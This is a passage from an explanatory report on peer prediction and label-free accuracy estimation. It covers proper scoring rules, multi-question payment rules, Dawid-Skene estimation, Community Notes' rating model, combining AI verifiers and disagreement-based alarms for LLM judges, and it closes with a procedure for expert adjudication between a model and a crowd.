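The payment must follow a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster the most, on average, for stating the probabilities they believe. One such formula is the logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome. When Maria reports a good meal, she scores log(0.71) = −0.34 if Tom reports the same and log(0.29) = −1.24 if he doesn't. The table shows her average score if Tom is honest.

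| Maria's meal | She reports "good" | She reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Bad | −0.75 | −0.69 |

Maria earns 0.06 more by reporting honestly in both rows, because an honest report produces the same forecast she would make herself. The researcher does the calculation, so she has to trust that it will be done correctly.

The researcher can add a constant to make every payment positive, and can scale the payments up until forming an opinion is worth the effort. The scale may have to be large. Someone who reports a good meal without visiting the restaurant scores −0.656 on average, while an honest visitor scores −0.632. If it takes a dollar to make up for the effort of a visit, the researcher has to pay more than $41 per point, which puts the best and worst payments about $37 apart.

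The researcher also has to know the starting probabilities and share them with the respondents. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities from past ratings. One person's experience must also help predict another's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for research in economic theory, notes that otherwise people do at least as well by always giving the same report.

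### When everyone gives the same answer

Maria and Tom could agree to report good meals without eating anything. Each would then score −0.34, better than the −0.63 they average by being honest. If Maria reported a bad meal while Tom still reported a good one, she would score only −0.62, and the same holds for Tom. Their agreement is an uninformative equilibrium, because neither gains by changing their report alone and the reports contain no evidence about the restaurant.

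*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives an example in which customers review a plumber who is probably good. A customer earns $1.54 if their report and another customer's are both positive, $2.62 if both are negative, and nothing if they differ. If the others are honest, a customer expects to earn a dollar more by telling the truth than by lying, and honest customers average about $1.41 each. But if all customers report bad service, whatever service they received, they earn $2.62 each. When there are two possible answers and the rule compares each report with only one other, at least one dishonest equilibrium always pays more than honesty.

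Jurca and Faltings' remedy is to compare each report with several others and pay the most for matching all but one of them. Even a good plumber occasionally fails, so honest customers sometimes produce this pattern, while customers who all give the same answer never do. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, keep the original method but choose the scoring rule so that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium. Both remedies require the researcher to know the starting probabilities.

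### What people did in experiments

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested several of these payment rules in an online game with 1,988 players. In each round, every player in a group secretly received a candy from the same house. One type of house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears otherwise. Players then told a clown which candy they had received, and the clown paid them according to everyone's claims. They played 20 or 30 rounds in groups of three or four and could see a summary of the others' earlier claims.

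| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Games that settled on an uninformative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | About 46%, all claiming M&M's |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, all claiming gummy bears |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5%, three players against one |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2%, all claiming M&M's |

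Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. The third and fourth rules largely prevented this coordination, but no group settled on telling the truth under either one. Under the fourth, telling the truth would have paid more than three times as much as all giving the same answer. Over half the players under the third rule gave answers that were close to random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what else to do.

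Another group of players received a flat $0.90 a round and played alone. Two thirds of them were honest throughout the game, compared with 15% to 20% under the first, third and fourth rules.

The game favored flat pay, however. Lehmann's (2024) review of more than 25 payment rules, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that honesty took no effort, since players only had to name the candy they had been given, and that the many rounds gave them time to learn to coordinate. Payment matters more when people have to work to find the answer.

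Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee in which people guessed which of two boxes was the real one. They could do an unpaid task to draw a marble from the real box as evidence. People who bet on other participants' answers did the task more often than people on flat pay, but less often than people paid for guessing correctly.

In another study, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people make forecasts. Those paid for coming close to the predictions of a panel of skilled forecasters were more accurate than those on flat pay, and about as accurate as those paid for matching the real outcomes. But the researchers had paid the panel for accuracy, so this was closer to scoring people against experts than to having a crowd score itself. Lehmann calls the evidence for all these rules "limited and generally weak".

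### Using several questions

Bayesian truth serum asks people to predict the vote so that it doesn't need to know the starting probabilities. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains the alternative, which is to ask each person several similar questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use the extra questions to measure how often two people would agree anyway.

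Suppose two students are grading essays by answering "Does this essay deserve to pass?" They both grade one essay, and each also grades another that their partner never sees. The score takes two steps:

1. Each student gets one point if they gave the same answer about the shared essay.
2. Each loses one point if they gave the same answer about their two separate essays.

Agreement about different essays can't come from seeing the same evidence, so the second step removes the credit for agreement due to habit and luck. Suppose half the essays deserve to pass, careful graders are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two careful graders are then both right on 64% of shared essays and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%.

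| What the two students do | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement on different essays | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grade carefully and honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always say "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always says "yes" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One is honest, the other reverses every answer | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
| Both reverse every answer | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |

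Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium under their rule scores higher than careful, honest work, even when people differ in ability. Reversing every answer scores equally well but takes just as much work. If each student is right with probability p, and a share h of the essays deserve to pass, their average honest score is 2(2p − 1)²h(1 − h). The rule therefore works best when both answers are common. With p = 0.8, the honest score falls from 0.18 when half the essays deserve to pass to 0.06 when 90% do.

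With more than two possible answers, near misses become a problem, because a grader who says "fair" and one who says "good" may have noticed the same strengths. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) introduced the correlated agreement rule, which counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often on the same question than on different questions. Suppose 30% of grades are "fair" and 40% are "good". On two different essays, the first grader will say "fair" and the second "good" 12% of the time. If this happens on 14% of the essays they both grade, the rule counts "fair" and "good" as a match.

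No equilibrium under this rule pays more than honesty, and answering without looking at the essays always pays less. The researcher must know which pairs of answers tend to go together, or estimate this from many questions. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for honesty to be strictly better than every lie, which is that no two answers match exactly the same set of answers. If "fair" and "good" match each other and themselves but not "poor", graders earn the same for either and have no reason to distinguish them.

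Researchers have tried a related multi-question rule, the peer truth serum, on students grading each other in a real class and on online workers answering questions about themselves. According to Lehmann, it slightly but significantly improved data quality in both studies.

### Paying for shared information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain the original rule, Bayesian truth serum and the multi-question rule with a single idea. Each of them pays people for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one person's report reduces the uncertainty about another's. For two reports x and y, the standard formula is

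sum, over every pair of answers, of P(x, y) log[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

P(x, y) is how often the two answers occur together, and P(x)P(y) is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. With logarithms to base 2, the two careful graders share 0.096 bits of information per essay. If one of them starts answering at random half the time, this falls to 0.024 bits, and if one always says "yes", it falls to zero. Distorting what they saw can reduce the information people share, but can't increase it. Variants of the formula measure the gap between P(x, y) and P(x)P(y) in other ways, and one of them gives exactly the 0.18 in the table.

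With enough questions, a rule of this kind can pay respondents at least as much for honesty as for any other strategy, whatever the other respondents do. But Kong and Schoenebeck also prove that no rule that works without knowing the starting probabilities can pay more when everyone tells the truth than when everyone swaps "yes" and "no", because the swap leaves the mutual information unchanged.

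### Any shared signal will do

The two students could also pass every essay longer than two pages and fail the rest, without reading any of them. If half the essays are that long, the students agree on every shared essay and on half of the separate ones, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, almost three times what careful graders earn. Their reports share one bit of information per essay, about ten times as much as the careful grades, but that bit only records whether the essay is longer than two pages.

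Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) raise this as their main objection in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. People who make no effort can still notice an essay's length, a restaurant's decor or the quality of a film's trailer, whereas Dasgupta and Ghosh assumed they could only guess at random. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that a rule that uses only people's reports, without knowing how their signals are distributed, cannot guarantee that careful honesty is the best-paid equilibrium. When careful work takes effort, every such rule has situations in which everyone is better off using a signal that takes little effort. The rule cannot identify which signal people are reporting, because grades based on length can have the same statistical pattern as careful grades in some other class.

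The rule also pays people who sincerely share a misconception, like the viewers misled by the television quiz in the earlier example.

Miller and colleagues had noticed part of the problem. An economist on a review panel may be able to guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal, and may move her report toward their view. Miller and colleagues suggest asking about each aspect separately, so that she rates the proposal once as an economist and once from the computer scientists' point of view. This helps with cues that the researcher can name in advance, but not with a misconception that the researcher shares, because the researcher would not know to ask about it.

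### Checking a few answers instead

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose a simpler way to pay graders. A trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, grades a random sample of the essays. Students earn money for agreeing with the assistant on those essays and a flat amount for the rest. Their pay no longer depends on what other students do, so there is nothing to coordinate on. The assistant must check at least this share of the essays to make careful grading worthwhile:

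cost of effort / (careful grader's average pay on a checked essay − lazy grader's average pay on a checked essay)

Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time and scores students with the two-step rule at $1 a point. A careful student agrees with the assistant on 74% of shared essays and 50% of separate ones, and so earns 24 cents on average. If length is unrelated to quality, a student who grades by length earns nothing. If careful grading costs 3 cents' worth of effort per essay, the assistant must check 0.03/0.24, or 12.5%, of the essays.

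Paying for agreement between students on the unchecked essays increases the number of checks needed. Grading by length would earn 50 cents on each unchecked essay and careful grading only 18 cents, so the assistant would have to check about 63% of the essays before careful grading paid better for everyone. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under fairly natural conditions, adding any of the peer prediction rules they examined never lowers that number.

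Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as "very wasteful of effort", because the share of answers that anyone can practically check is too small to motivate people. That depends largely on the stakes. At $10 a point, flat pay with checks requires checking only 1.25% of the essays, because each check matters ten times as much. Adding peer prediction would still require checking about 58%, since higher stakes also increase the profit from grading by length. But large bonuses that depend on a few checks may seem unfair to students, and the comparison ignores the cost of the payments. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a grading system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years.

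De Alfaro and colleagues combine the two approaches. They arrange students in layers, check only the top layer against trusted grades, and score each lower layer against the one above it. Honest grading is then the only equilibrium, provided the checks give the top layer enough reason to be honest and every student knows which layer they are in.

Spot checks fail if the trusted evaluator makes the same mistake as the crowd. They also can't help when nobody can find the correct answer to any of the questions. But where experts can settle a few cases at reasonable cost, paying human raters based on spot checks seems better than using peer prediction alone.

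### The respondent who is right alone

A high peer prediction score shows that a person's answers are related to other people's answers. The score is evidence of accuracy only if the truth is the main reason the answers are related. This assumption is called conditional independence, and the scores can't be used to test it.

The problem is clearest when one person knows more than everyone else. Lehmann gives the example of a game that rewards two players for typing the same label for a picture. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. The multi-question rule can also reward people for hiding what they know. In Wilkening and colleagues' data on the 50 state capitals, the majority was right on 26 questions and wrong on 24. Suppose a geographer answers all 50 correctly, while everyone else gives the majority's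 answers. The geographer averages 0.12, while anyone who follows the crowd averages 0.30.

Under the multi-question rule, a lone geographer can more than double their score by copying the crowd's 24 mistakes. If other geographers take part, two of them score about 0.45 when the rule compares them with each other. Correct answers score higher than the majority's only if more than about 35% of the other respondents also know them. Bayesian truth serum can reward a smaller group of experts because it also uses predictions of how many people will agree with them.

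## Estimating accuracy from patterns of agreement

Peer prediction pays people according to how often they agree across many questions. Statisticians use the same counts of agreement to estimate how often each respondent is right. This method needs at least three respondents and a long list of questions, but no answer key and no vote predictions.

### Three respondents

Suppose a model and two separate crowds answer the same yes/no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Each crowd's consensus counts as one respondent. Suppose also that the three respondents' answers are independent given the correct answer, and that each respondent is as accurate when the correct answer is "yes" as when it is "no".

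Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and multiply two respondents' answers to each question. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. The average product, m, is therefore the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If the two are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

m₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three respondents make three pairs, so there are three equations for three unknown accuracies. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves only one unknown:

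(2p₁ − 1)² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, crowd A 80% and crowd B 70%. The average products are 0.48 for the model and crowd A, 0.32 for the model and crowd B, and 0.24 for the two crowds. Someone who knows only these three averages can calculate 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, which makes the model's accuracy 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for crowd A and 70% for crowd B.

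Of any two respondents, the one who agrees more often with an independent third is more accurate, provided the third does better than chance. The model and crowd A disagree on 26% of questions, as in the report's first example. Crowd B agrees with the model on 66% of questions and with crowd A on 62%, so the model is more accurate than crowd A. The comparison works even though crowd B is the least accurate of the three.

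The standard error of the model's estimated accuracy is about 8 percentage points with 100 questions and about 2.5 with 1,000.

### How shared errors reverse the result

Crowd B allows a fair comparison of the other two only if its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Suppose the crowds now rely on some of the same misleading websites. They are still right 80% and 70% of the time, but they are both wrong on 15% of questions instead of 6%. Their average product rises from 0.24 to 0.60, while the model's average product with each crowd stays the same.

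| Respondent | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when the crowds share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Crowd A | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Crowd B | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The best respondent now looks like the worst. By the disagreement identity, the estimates in the last column imply that the model wins 7% of its disputes with crowd A, when it really wins 69%. A much smaller overlap would still put crowd A's estimated accuracy above the model's, since this happens once both crowds are wrong on more than 8% of questions, only two percentage points above the figure for independent errors. Asking more questions would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

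With three respondents, this usually goes undetected, because three equations can nearly always be solved for three unknowns. The formula gives crowd A an impossible accuracy, above 100%, only if the crowds agree on more than about 83% of questions.

With a fourth respondent, the observer can detect the problem. Suppose a second model joins, with an accuracy of 85% and errors unrelated to anyone else's. The agreement rates of the six pairs now give six equations for only four unknown accuracies, and the equations contradict each other. Assuming that one pair shares errors removes the contradiction, but that pair could be either the two crowds or the two models.

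| Respondent | Accuracy if the crowds share errors | Accuracy if the models share errors |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 75% |
| Second model | 85% | 72% |
| Crowd A | 80% | 97% |
| Crowd B | 70% | 82% |

Both columns predict the same frequency for every combination of the four answers, so asking more questions cannot show which column is right. A trusted judge could settle the matter quickly. Suppose the judge rules on five randomly chosen disputes between the first model and crowd A, and the observer accepts the first column if the judge sides with the model in at least two. That choice will be correct about 95% of the time, whichever column is true.

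### Nearly always right or nearly always wrong

The formula gives the square of 2p₁ − 1, so it can't distinguish 90% accuracy from 10%. Three respondents right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as the original three. The usual remedy is to assume that most respondents do better than chance, as Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) also suggest in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*.

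The assumption that most respondents beat chance fails on questions that mislead most people. Suppose the model is right on 90% of a set of trick questions, and two crowds are right on 40% and 30%. The formula has two solutions, these true accuracies and a second set with the model at 10% and the crowds at 60% and 70%. Most respondents beat chance only in the second set, so the method selects it and wrongly estimates the model's accuracy at 10%.

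Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj point out in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) that both solutions remain even when errors are perfectly independent, so somebody has to choose between them. If the calculation shows that one respondent got either everything right or everything wrong, checking one question is enough. In the trick-question example, one checked answer from the model would favor the correct solution by nine to one.

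### Dawid and Skene's loop

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method of this kind and applied it to doctors' assessments of patients. Their model gives each respondent a separate accuracy for each true answer, since a doctor might recognize 95% of sick patients but only 70% of healthy ones. When there are more than two possible answers, it also estimates which wrong answers each respondent tends to give.

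The true answers and the accuracies are both unknown, but either would be easy to estimate from the other. The usual fitting procedure therefore alternates between them:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer key.
2. Mark every respondent against the key to estimate their accuracies.
3. Work out how likely each answer is to be right, giving accurate respondents more weight.
4. Use these probabilities as the new key, and repeat from step 2 until the estimates stop changing.

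On a yes/no question, a respondent who is right with probability p, whether the true answer is yes or no, gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). The weights are 2.20 for the model, which is 90% accurate, 1.39 for crowd A at 80%, and 0.85 for crowd B at 70%. If both crowds contradict the model, the totals are almost tied, at 2.24 for the crowds and 2.20 for the model.

When errors are independent, the first round estimates the model's accuracy at 89% and the crowds' at 85% and 77%. The crowds' estimates are too high because their own votes helped set the key. Further rounds move the estimates toward the true values of 90%, 80% and 70%. When the crowds share errors, the first round estimates the model's accuracy at 80% and the crowds' at 94% and 86%, and further rounds lower the model's estimate to 75%. By then crowd A has more weight than the model and the other crowd combined, so the final key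 is identical to crowd A's answers.

The loop can also settle on a worse solution when a better one exists, because each round only improves on the one before. Parisi and colleagues warn that majority voting can be a poor starting point.

### When the consensus is the answer key

William Batchelder, a mathematical psychologist, and Kimball Romney, an anthropologist, developed a similar approach called cultural consensus theory. Their 1988 paper, *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, assumes that each person knows some share of the answers, called their competence, and guesses the rest. On yes/no questions with unbiased guessing, someone who knows 80% of the answers guesses half of the other 20% correctly and is right 90% of the time. Competence therefore equals the 2p − 1 in the three-respondent formula, and the average product for two people is their competences multiplied together.

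Anthropologists use the theory to learn what a community believes, such as which illnesses its members consider contagious. They first check that one set of answers can explain most of the agreement. A common rule of thumb is that the strongest pattern in the data must be at least three times as strong as the next. If a community has two schools of thought, the data will usually fail this test, and a single answer key would misrepresent both.

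Shared errors are not a problem when the goal is to describe what a community believes. If everyone in a community wrongly believes that an illness is contagious, then "contagious" is the correct description of their belief. But someone who uses the same calculation to find out whether the illness is contagious will recover the belief and may mistake it for medical fact. The competence scores then measure how well each person knows what the others think.

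### Ranking many respondents at once

With 100 respondents there are 4,950 pairs, and chance makes some of the counts misleading. Parisi and colleagues use them all together. They replace the average product with the covariance, which removes any agreement that arises only because two respondents both say "yes" a lot. Under conditional independence, the covariance of respondents i and j is

(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²)

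Here π is balanced accuracy, the average of a respondent's accuracy on "yes" questions and on "no" questions, and b is the share of questions whose answer is "yes" minus the share whose answer is "no". Each off-diagonal entry in the table of covariances is the product of two numbers, one for each respondent in the pair, and a standard calculation finds these numbers. They (the leading eigenvector) rank the respondents by balanced accuracy and also serve as weights for a vote.

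In simulations with 100 respondents, 600 questions and balanced accuracies between 30% and 80%, the method ranked the best respondent first at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time.

Parisi and colleagues also added a "cartel", a group that tries to match its own false answer key. The covariances then contain two multiplication tables, one for the honest respondents and one for the cartel. If the cartel's key is unrelated to the truth and its table is the weaker one, the weighted vote ignores the cartel, given enough questions, while a simple majority vote does not. In the simulations, the weighted vote remained nearly perfect when a fifth of the respondents belonged to the cartel, but every method failed when the cartel was too large.

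Even a small cartel can be too large if honest people often make mistakes. Each group's strength depends on the sum of (2π − 1)² over its members, where π is the probability that an honest member answers correctly or that a cartel member matches the cartel's own key. For eighty honest people who are right 60% of the time, the sum is 80 × 0.04 = 3.2. For six cartel members who match their key 90% of the time, it is 6 × 0.64 = 3.84, so the calculation would wrongly identify them as the experts. Six people who copied their answers from the same unreliable website, with a few slips, would have the same effect without conspiring.

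A simpler method requires no algebra and ranks people by how often they agree with everyone else. Ralf Kurvers and colleagues tested it in *How to Detect High-Performing Individuals and Groups* (2019), using breast and skin cancer diagnoses, geopolitical forecasts and general-knowledge answers. They found that people whose decisions were more similar to others' were also more accurate. In the example with independent errors, the model agrees with the other two sources 70% of the time on average, compared with 68% for crowd A and 64% for crowd B. When the crowds share errors, their averages rise to 77% and 73%, and the model drops from first place to last.

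### Agreement between people who usually disagree

If researchers know which respondents tend to share errors, they can give less credit for agreement among them. Community Notes, a fact-checking program on the social network X (formerly Twitter), learns this from the ratings themselves. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether each note is helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the program's original title, describe the model that decides which notes to show:

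predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program sets the viewpoints and all its other parameters so that its predictions come as close as possible to the actual ratings. Its input doesn't include anyone's politics. In practice, raters who like and dislike the same notes end up with similar viewpoints.

Suppose raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the average rating is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. One note gets a "helpful" rating from 90% of the first camp but only 10% of the second. If 90 of its 100 raters come from the first camp, its overall approval is 82%. Another note has 70% approval in both camps. A simple vote would rank the first note higher. In the model, viewpoint accounts for the first note's popularity, so its helpfulness score is zero, while the second note's is 0.2.

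The real model also penalizes large values, and the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. The public sees a note only if its helpfulness reaches 0.40, which requires approval from people who usually disagree.

Twitter had previously shown a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. In a survey experiment in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by that rule were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. People who saw notes chosen by the new kind of model were 41% less likely to agree. The researchers used this survey to pick the best of several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a new survey the following April, the reduction was 26%. Neither survey measured whether the notes were true.

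The model can only discount errors that are more common in one camp than the other. Left-wing and right-wing raters may be equally likely to think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. A note that repeated this mistake would have support from both sides, which the model would treat as the best possible evidence in the note's favor.

Deciding which raters to trust is also difficult. The original version fitted the model once, labeled the notes provisionally, dropped raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, and then fitted the model again. This filter, together with some checks on raters' own notes, removed about half the raters. In September 2022, the program also began requiring new contributors' ratings to agree with the final labels before they could write notes.

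*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found signs that people responded to the new rule by conforming. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who were active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and their estimated viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The new rule may not be the only cause, because this was a before-and-after comparison and the company changed owners in the same period. But if people adjust their ratings to match the expected outcome, their agreement is no longer independent evidence.

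Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are steady once viewpoint and leniency are accounted for, even if they disagree with the majority. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) argue that this kind of weighting is a natural idea but doesn't work, because any model that equates consistency with quality, including Dawid and Skene's, will rate a predictable partisan as reliable. Their model instead estimates how closely each rater's ratings follow the quality of notes after removing the effect of viewpoint. On 45 million ratings, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy. Because there is no answer key for helpfulness, they measured accuracy as closeness to an estimate based on many more ratings.

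Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, avoided that problem by simulating notes and setting the true helpfulness of each one. They found that the algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes.

### Combining AI verifiers without labels

Developers often have a language model write many answers to the same question and use other models, called verifiers, to pick the best one. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) combine the verifiers' scores without an answer key. They first tried a successor to Parisi and colleagues' method, which also uses the way three verifiers vary together to estimate accuracy separately for right and wrong answers. It did worse than a simple average of the scores in 7 of 10 tests, apparently because the verifiers shared errors.

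FUSE tries to reduce this dependence before it estimates anything. It turns each verifier's score into a yes or no, with a cutoff that can be anywhere on the scale. To choose the cutoffs, it takes three verifiers at a time and divides their three-way covariance by the ordinary covariance of two of them. If the verifiers' errors are independent, this ratio depends only on the third verifier, so it stays the same whichever two others are used. FUSE picks the cutoffs that make the ratio vary least. It then estimates each verifier's accuracies, uses them to calculate how likely each answer is to be right, and fits a weighted combination of the original scores to those probabilities.

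A ratio that varies a lot proves that some verifiers' errors are related, but a steady ratio doesn't prove that they are all independent. In the example of two models and two crowds, half the questions have the answer "yes", and every three-way covariance and every ratio is zero, so this check would miss the shared errors.

The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer on three tests. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a very difficult test across many subjects. The third test uses modified problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist.

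| Test | Random choice | Simple average | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (answers by Llama 3.3 70B) | 42.9% | 60.1% | 66.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (answers by Gemini 3 Pro) | 52.1% | 51.4% | 54.3% |
| Olympiad shortlist (answers by Qwen3-30B) | 53.3% | 63.8% | 63.8% |

FUSE beat the simple average in all ten tests where the older method had mostly lost. On the Olympiad problems, the verifiers were about equally good and their errors were nearly independent, so there was little reason to weight them differently. The Humanity's Last Exam test used only questions with at least one correct answer to choose from, and FUSE beat a random choice there by about 14 questions out of 649. These results are good evidence that agreement can reveal useful differences between verifiers, but weaker evidence about errors that nearly all the verifiers share, which the method cannot correct.

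### What disagreement alone can prove

The methods so far rely on assumptions about how errors are related to estimate accuracy. Corrada-Emmanuel's logical alarm needs no such assumption, but it can only show that at least one judge falls below a chosen standard.

Suppose two judges each grade the same 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. The first accepts 60 and the second accepts 20. The standard requires each judge to be right on more than 60% of the acceptable answers and more than 60% of the unacceptable ones. Nobody knows how many answers are acceptable, so the alarm tries every possibility:

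- If 34 or more are acceptable, the second judge has accepted at most 20 of them, which is less than 60%.
- If 33 or fewer are acceptable, then at least 67 are unacceptable. The first judge has rejected at most 40 of them, which is also less than 60%.

One of the judges must therefore fail the standard, but the alarm can't show which, because that depends on the unknown number of acceptable answers. If the standard were 50%, the alarm would not go off, because both judges could meet it with, for example, 30 acceptable answers.

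Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, applied the method to 25 comparisons between chatbot answers. The two graders were GPT-4 and the researchers who had created the test. Each verdict was a win for one of the chatbots or a tie, so there are 351 possible combinations of how many times each verdict appears in the answer key. In the companion paper, Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm sounds whenever the graders are required to be more than 46% accurate on every verdict. One of the graders had been right on only about 14% of the ties, as judged by the votes of human experts, so the warning was correct but the problem was much worse than it indicated.

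This version uses only each judge's totals, so it would not detect the disagreement between two judges who gave the same totals but never agreed on any item. A more detailed version can detect it because it counts how often they agree item by item.

The test can treat a proposed answer key as one more judge. If the test raises no alarm for two judges alone but raises one when the key is added, then the key or at least one of the judges falls below the standard. The same reasoning applies to a crowd's consensus.

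Since agreement rules nothing out, the alarm can't detect shared errors. In the three-respondent example with crowds that share errors, the disagreement rates are 26%, 34% and 20%, so the three error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. The true error rates add up to 60 points and the mistaken estimates to about 46, so both are logically possible.

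## Using experts to judge between model and crowd

In the example of two models and two crowds, a trusted judge could settle whether the model or the crowd is wrong by ruling on five disputes, which no amount of data on agreement could do. But someone has to choose the judge, and it is hard to tell who is good enough without an answer key.

How reliable an expert needs to be depends on the odds before the expert is consulted. In the example where the model is right 90% of the time and the crowd 80%, the model is right in 18 of 26 disputes. Suppose an expert sides with the crowd in one of these disputes and is right on a share q of disputed questions, whichever side has the right answer. The odds for the model change from 18:8 to 18(1 − q):8q. The crowd is then more likely to be right only if q is above 18/26, or 69%. A less reliable expert's verdict shouldn't reverse anyone's view, even if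 the expert knows far more than the average member of the crowd.

An expert's general reputation is a poor guide to q, because disputed questions are usually harder than the rest. The expert's record on similar questions whose answers later became known is better evidence. Radiologists can build such a record when biopsies confirm or contradict their readings, but people who judge research proposals rarely learn how the ones they rejected would have turned out.

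### Experts and lay crowds

On some tasks a lay crowd does nearly as well as experts. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, while 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk rated the articles after reading only the headline and opening. The average ratings of small, politically balanced crowds correlated with the fact-checkers' average as strongly as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, a summary of later research, puts the necessary crowd size at about 20. Balance matters because Democrats and Republicans each flag more of the other side's content, and these biases roughly cancel in a balanced crowd.

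This doesn't quite make the crowd as good as a fact-checker. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.6 on average. If their errors were independent, each one's ratings would correlate at √0.6, or 0.77, with the articles' true accuracy, and the average of all three would correlate at 0.90. Even perfect ratings would therefore correlate at only 0.90 with that average. A crowd that correlates at 0.6 with the average would correlate at 0.6/0.90, or about 0.66, with the truth, which is lower than a single fact-checker's 0.77. If the fact-checkers share a bias, the comparison is even less informative, because the crowd may get credit for sharing it.

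Laypeople did worse on fresh news. In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) collected 12,883 ratings of 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple voting rules nor machine learning models trained on the crowd's ratings performed as well as professional fact-checkers. The crowd did best when the researchers used only people with high political knowledge. Professional experience can matter too. The art professionals were much better than graduate students at recognizing expensive works.

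### How to run an adjudication

Small choices in the design of an adjudication can decide who wins. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Draw disputed questions at random, and mix in some questions on which the model and the crowd agree.
2. Remove any sign of who gave which answer, and shuffle the order.
3. Give the experts the evidence they would need to work out the answer themselves.
4. Have each expert write down a verdict and a reason before talking to anyone else, with "both wrong" and "no single right answer" among the options.
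5. Give every question to at least two experts and report how often they agree.

Random sampling is necessary because people are selective about what they challenge. *Trust the crowd*, a study of crowdsourced fact-checking, cites a finding that lay fact-checkers more often check claims from people with opposing views. The sample should include cases where the model and crowd agree, because disputes alone show only the gap in accuracy between them, not how accurate either is. Experts might also look for faults if they knew every question was contested.

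Hiding the source of an answer takes more than removing a name, because a language model's style can give it away, especially in the reasons it gives. In the studies by Cecil and Freedman and by Atasoy and colleagues, the adjudicators saw the model's comments. Researchers can ask adjudicators for one verdict before they see the comments and another after, and report both.

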